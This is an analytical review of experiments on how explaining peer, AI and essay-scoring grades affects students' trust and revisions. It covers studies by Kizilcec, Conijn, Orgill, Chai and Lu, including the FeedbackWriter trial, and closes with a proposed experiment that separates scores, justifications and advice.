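A dispute over homework grades in a large university class inspired the experiment in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016). Some students noticed that their grades were lower than those of classmates with a different teaching assistant. The instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically for harsh and lenient markers, and the students calmed down. But they were upset again after the instructor showed them the original and adjusted grades.

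Kizilcec recreated these steps in an online course where learners graded one another's essays and needed good enough grades to earn a certificate. A statistical procedure corrected the peer grades for each grader's leniency and reliability. Learners also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec took that grade as the one they expected. The 103 learners saw one of three messages, chosen at random:

- The grade, with a statement that it came from their peers
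- The grade, with an explanation that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for the peers' "bias and accuracy in grading"
- The grade and the same explanation, with each peer's original grade and the adjustments that led to the final one

On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the calculation, how fair the grading was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table shows the average of these four ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. "Lower than expected" means learners had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they received.

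| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, method and peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system over a point less than the others. This gap disappeared among learners who also saw the method, but was almost as large again among those who saw both the method and the peer grades. Averaged over all learners, trust did not differ significantly by which message they saw.

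Kizilcec's account is that people who get the grade they expected have little reason to study an explanation. People who get a lower grade than they expected look for a reason, and they may accept the grade if they think the procedure was fair. Seeing the peer grades may have confused learners, who rated their understanding lower, or may have drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. The peer grades also gave learners something to dispute, such as one grade far below the rest, and losing trust was reasonable if that grade was wrong.

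The results only partly support the conclusion that explanations restore trust until they give too much information. Each of the six averages comes from about 17 learners. The gap closed partly because satisfied learners who saw the method reported less trust than those who saw only the grade (3.70 against 4.18), although Kizilcec treats satisfied learners' trust as unaffected. One of the four ratings measured understanding of the calculation, and an explanation could raise that rating without increasing confidence in the grade. The explanation also presented the procedure as a correction for bias, so it was partly reassurance.

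### Explanations that left trust unchanged

Conijn, Kahr and Snijders tested explanations of an automated essay scoring system in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*. They first studied what students needed to know about such a system, then combined the answers with published guidelines for explaining AI. This led to two kinds of explanation, a written account of how the system scores essays in general and a statement of how accurate it is, which they compared with no explanation.

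Neither explanation affected students' trust or motivation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially the difference between it and the grade students gave themselves. Students had helped to shape the explanations, so a lack of interest in the information is unlikely to be why they had no effect, though people can want information that doesn't change their minds.

Like Kizilcec's experiment, this one found that the gap between expected and received grades mattered a great deal, and neither found that explanations changed trust on average. Kizilcec found an effect only by looking at disappointed learners separately. An average over all students could hide such an effect, but that is no reason to assume there was one among the students Conijn and colleagues tested. Conijn and colleagues advise anyone studying explanations to take the grade into account.

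Neither experiment gave students the reasons for their own scores. Suppose the writer of the patience essay expected a 4 out of 6 for Organization and got a 2. The student might learn from a system-wide explanation that the program imitates human raters, and from an accuracy statement that it usually comes within a point of them. Neither would help the student see what was wrong with the story. The student might even take the accuracy statement as a sign that this score was one of the program's mistakes. The null result is therefore evidence that general explanations don't remedy disappointment, but it isn't evidence against justifications, which nobody tried.

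### A statement and a quiz about the grader

Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, got a more positive result from a similar explanation. In their study, 155 students in an introductory programming course at a US university read short pieces of code and described in plain English what each one did. A grader built on GPT-4 then marked each answer right or wrong and wrote feedback on it.

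Before starting, 81 randomly chosen students read a statement about the grader and took a quiz on it. The statement said that the developers had used real student answers, and that the grader was about as accurate as a person and judged overall meaning instead of looking for keywords. It also warned that the grader was occasionally wrong and suggested rewording an answer marked incorrect. With each question, these students then saw how many student answers the researchers had tested the grader on and what share it had marked correctly. The other 74 students knew only that an AI would grade them.

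The table shows some of the students' ratings afterwards, on a scale from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

| Survey statement, shortened | With statement and quiz | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The feedback helped me improve my explanations | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| I am satisfied with the grader overall | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |

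Only the difference in perceived accuracy was statistically significant, and because the survey compared the groups on nine statements, one result of that strength could easily occur by chance. Even if the effect is real, it may be shallow, because the first group had just passed a quiz that included a question on how the grader's accuracy compared with that of human graders, and some students may have repeated what they had read. The first group was no more willing to let the grader mark their exams.

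Both groups received the same written feedback on their answers, so this experiment doesn't test the value of reasons for a particular mark either. The general explanation also didn't seem to make particular marks easier to accept. Among students who answered an open question about bad experiences, 26% of the first group and 30% of the second called the grader too strict, while 19% and 14%, respectively, complained of unclear feedback.

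A general explanation can help correct mistaken beliefs, whether or not it raises trust. Orgill and colleagues cite earlier research in which students thought a grader looked only for keywords and, as a result, often chose poor strategies for answering. Such a belief is understandable. The regular grader in Orgill and colleagues' course, for example, relied on pairs of neighbouring words, and a student who had worked out something about that grader would have needed to be told that the new one was different.

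### Explaining the method, or making it easier to read

*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026), a poster from the American Educational Research Association's annual meeting, reports that telling learners how SHAP divides up a score increased their stated trust in a language model's essay scores.

The researchers also looked at computational thinking, which is roughly the ability to set out a problem so that a computer could solve it. Learners with more of it did not respond differently to the disclosure, but trust was highest among those with a moderate amount. Perhaps learners with little computational thinking found the system hard to understand, while those with a lot could imagine how it might go wrong, but this is a guess.

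Trust that comes from understanding SHAP is not necessarily deserved. Learning how SHAP works gives a student reason to think it divides up the score sensibly, but not that the score itself is sound. Kumar and Boulanger, for example, used SHAP to find that a scorer gave credit for sentence fragments. If hearing about a respectable method is enough to raise students' trust, it would also raise their trust in a bad scorer.

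Hartmann and Hobert (2023), in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, studied the presentation of scores rather than technical explanation methods. In their experiment with 245 students at a German university, visual elements made an essay-scoring system easier for students to understand, and so they trusted it more, even when the visuals came with little information. Combining the visuals with more detail about the AI risked overloading students, which fits Kizilcec's finding that extra information can undermine an explanation that works. Hartmann and Hobert's advice is easy to follow, but a clear display also makes a wrong score look more trustworthy.

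### A note with reasons, in an imaginary course

In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, Chai, Ma and colleagues (2024) had 145 Chinese college students read short, imaginary scenarios in which a teacher or an AI system graded a student's class performance. One group read that the grader attached a note explaining the basis for the grade, and the other read that the grader gave no explanation. The table shows the average fairness ratings for an end-of-course evaluation, where a higher number means fairer.

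| Grader | With a note | Without a note |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 5.90 | 4.50 |
| Teacher | 5.87 | 3.97 |

A note explaining the score raised students' fairness rating of the AI system by 1.4, about one standard deviation of all the ratings, and of the teacher by 1.9. Students considered the AI fairer than the teacher when there was no note, but saw no real difference when there was one. In another of the paper's three studies, students rated the AI as fairer largely because they thought its grading was more transparent. These results fit poorly with the claim that students find unexplained scores less convincing when they come from a machine, since these students were at least as suspicious of an unexplained score from a teacher.

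However, participants in the experiment didn't receive grades or read explanations. They rated the idea of an explanation and could imagine a good one, while a real one might contain a mistake or a criticism that the student rejects. The other group's description also mentioned that there was no explanation, which students who get only a score may not think about. The experiment shows that students regard reasons as part of fair grading, but not how they would react to specific criticism of their own writing.

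### What the trust experiments have in common

The table compares what students learned in each experiment and what they said afterwards.

| Experiment | What students learned | What changed in their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | How a procedure adjusted peer grades, with or without the peer grades | Disappointment no longer went with lower trust when they saw only the procedure |
| Conijn and colleagues | How an essay scorer works, or how accurate it is | Nothing measurable in trust or motivation |
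| Orgill and colleagues | How a grader works and how accurate it is on each question | Higher perceived accuracy, but no greater willingness to let it grade exams |
| *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* | How SHAP works | Higher trust |
| Hartmann and Hobert | Scores presented with visual elements, and more or less detail about the AI | Better understanding and higher trust, with a risk of overload |
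| Chai and colleagues | That a grader in a story had explained a grade | Higher perceived fairness |

The studies probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. Orgill and colleagues had just told their students that the grading was accurate, which could easily change answers to "Was the grading accurate?" without changing answers to a question about trust in general. The stakes also differed. Kizilcec's learners needed the grade for a certificate, Orgill and colleagues' students were earning a small amount of extra credit, and Chai and colleagues' participants had nothing at stake.

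All six experiments measured trust by asking students about it. Trust can also be judged by whether students accept a score, appeal against it or follow the advice that came with it, and their stated opinions may not predict these actions. Orgill and colleagues describe an earlier study of an AI grader for mathematical proofs. Students who used the grader wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students without it, but only about half said they were satisfied with it.

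More trust is not always better for students, either. Orgill and colleagues describe another study in which the grader's mistakes were deliberate. Students were less likely to notice when it marked a wrong answer as right, and they learned less as a result. Only some students learned less when it marked a right answer as wrong. Students seldom have a reason to question a mark they like, so an explanation that makes them more trusting could make them even less likely to notice mistakes in their favour. For example, a student who gets an undeserved 5 for Organization may never learn that the story has a gap.

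### FeedbackWriter and students' revisions

The best evidence of what students do comes from a trial of FeedbackWriter, the tool behind the University of Michigan project that Michigan Engineering described. Lu, Ju and colleagues ran the trial in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants (*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, 2026). Students wrote two essays applying economics to real events, such as the effects of a tax on agricultural water, and revised each essay after receiving comments on a first draft.

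The rubric for these essays is a long checklist of economic points. One item, for instance, requires the student to explain that consumers and producers both bear the burden of a tax. For each item, FeedbackWriter uses GPT-4o in three steps:

1. It finds the sentences in the essay that address the item.
2. It judges whether the essay meets the item.
3. It drafts a comment, which is praise if the item is met and otherwise usually a question that hints at the gap.

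The assistant sees the highlighted sentences, the judgment and the draft comment side by side, and can change any of them. The final comment box starts empty, so the student receives only what the assistant enters. Lu and colleagues cite a study that gives some reason for this caution. Students who didn't know where comments on their academic writing came from rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and less than 20% of the instructors'.

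For the first essay, some assistants and their sections used FeedbackWriter, and the rest used a version without AI suggestions. The two groups swapped for the second essay. Both groups of assistants had the same rubric and collection of comments from earlier semesters.

| Average score | First draft | Final draft | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI suggestions | 47% | 69% | 23 |
| Without AI suggestions | 50% | 67% | 17 |

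(The first row's gain differs from the gap between its drafts because of rounding.) The final drafts scored 5 percentage points higher with AI suggestions, or roughly two more rubric items per essay, after accounting for the quality of the first draft and for differences between students, assistants and assignments.

The 5-point gain is about 0.3 of the standard deviation of the final scores, which was 17 points. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to just above the 60th. Lu and colleagues report a larger effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which would move the same student to about the 70th percentile. They probably compared the gain with the smaller variation that remained after the adjustments. Either way, comments on a single draft produced a useful improvement.

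There was no sign that the AI suggestions helped students learn more economics. The day after the final draft was due, students could take an optional test on the ideas in the assignment. Scores averaged 59% with AI suggestions and 56% without. An analysis that adjusted for the quality of the final draft found no significant difference, but it would have missed any learning that came from revising better. The raw three-point gap probably reflects the mix of tests, because more of the scores without AI came from the second assignment, where both groups did much worse.

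Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice, because a revision usually gives them only one chance to work on each idea. The assistants didn't save time either, so the tool's benefit was in the comments.

### Why the trial doesn't isolate the value of reasons

All the students in the FeedbackWriter trial received comments from an assistant who had the rubric, so the trial does not prove that explaining a score improves writing. It compares comments written with AI suggestions to comments written without them, and the two sets differed in several ways. Comments on an essay averaged 286 words with AI suggestions and 157 without. Students with AI-assisted comments also received more separate messages on their first drafts, about 10.5 compared with 6.6 on the first assignment and about 15.1 compared with 7.5 on the second.

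The comments also differed in content. A language model rated 89% of the AI-assisted comments on problems and solutions as giving students something to act on, compared with 76% of the other comments. It rated 93% as helping students find the answer for themselves, compared with 82%. Across all comments, it rated the tone as supportive in 97% of the AI-assisted ones and 81% of the others. Students might have revised better because they got more comments, clearer advice or more encouragement, but the trial can't separate these effects.

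The improvement was greater when assistants used more of the AI's critical suggestions. The suggestions may have caused this, but differences between the drafts could also explain it. Assistants chose how many suggestions to use, and they would naturally use more on a draft with many gaps, which is easier for the student to improve.

The rubric also makes justifying a score almost the same as giving revision feedback. A student who learns that an economics essay lost credit for never mentioning producers knows what to add. Organization is different, because a student can know that a story has no middle and still not know how to write one. FeedbackWriter's success with checklists is therefore weak evidence about explanations of trait scores.

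Another difficulty is that GPT-4o scored the drafts through the same process that FeedbackWriter uses to decide which comments to suggest. If the model misses a point that an essay already makes, and the assistant accepts the suggested comment, the student may state the point more plainly and get a higher score, even though the essay was already correct. An expert who checked 60 of the essays agreed with the model on 84.6% of rubric items. This is reassuring about the scores in general, but the remaining errors could still have favoured the group whose comments came from the same process.

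Michigan Engineering reports that assistants accepted about 88% of the AI's judgments and corrected the rest, so they would have caught some of these errors. But removing the doubt would require revision scores from people who didn't know which comments a student had received.

The trial offers a little evidence about scores without reasons, and it gives no sign that lower scores made students work harder. Before revising, students saw a provisional score from the assistant along with the comments. When first drafts were of similar quality, students with low provisional scores revised about as well as students with high ones. However, the scores weren't randomly assigned, and they didn't count toward the grade, so a recorded score might have had more effect.

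### Separating the score, the reasons and the advice

A decisive experiment would score every essay in the same way and vary only what the student sees with the score. For the patience essay's 2 out of 6 for Organization, the groups might see these invented texts:

| Group | What the student would see |
|---|---|
| Bare score | "Organization: 2 out of 6" |
| Justification | The score, and "The opening calls patience hard, but nothing in the story makes the wait difficult." |
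| Revision feedback | The score, and "Add two events between reaching the bus and the others' arrival, and tell how you felt at each." |

A fourth group could receive both the justification and the advice, since many writing programs combine scores and comments. The two texts should be about equally long, or the experiment would repeat the problem with FeedbackWriter's longer comments. The justification should also give the actual reasons for the score, or the experiment would show only the effect of a plausible paragraph. Researchers could use a simple scorer whose reasons they can check, or real reasons from human raters.

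Students should write down the score they expect before they see the real one. Kizilcec's results suggest that a justification might matter most to students who expected a 4 and got a 2, and an average over the whole class could hide this. Students should also be randomly assigned to groups within each class, so that every group has the same teachers.

Raters who don't know which group each student was in would then score the revision and, a few weeks later, a new essay written without help. The new essay matters because a student can follow advice without learning from it. If students who received only justifications wrote better new essays than students who received only scores, that would support Sadler's view that learners improve by coming to understand the standard. If only the group with advice improved, and only in its revisions, schools would have less reason to pay for justifications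 as a teaching aid, though students might still be entitled to them.

The same experiment could measure trust through behaviour. On a practice essay that doesn't count, researchers could make some scores wrong on purpose, let students appeal, and tell them the truth afterwards. A good explanation should lead to more appeals against wrong scores and fewer against right ones. If appeals fell equally for both, the explanation would only have made students more compliant.

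Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed 350 students, or 175 per group, to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between two conditions. At that group size, the proposed experiment would need 525 students for the three groups in the table. If justification and advice differed by only 0.20, which is quite possible for two short texts about the same weakness, it would need nearly 1,200. Few courses are that large, so several schools would probably have to run the experiment together.
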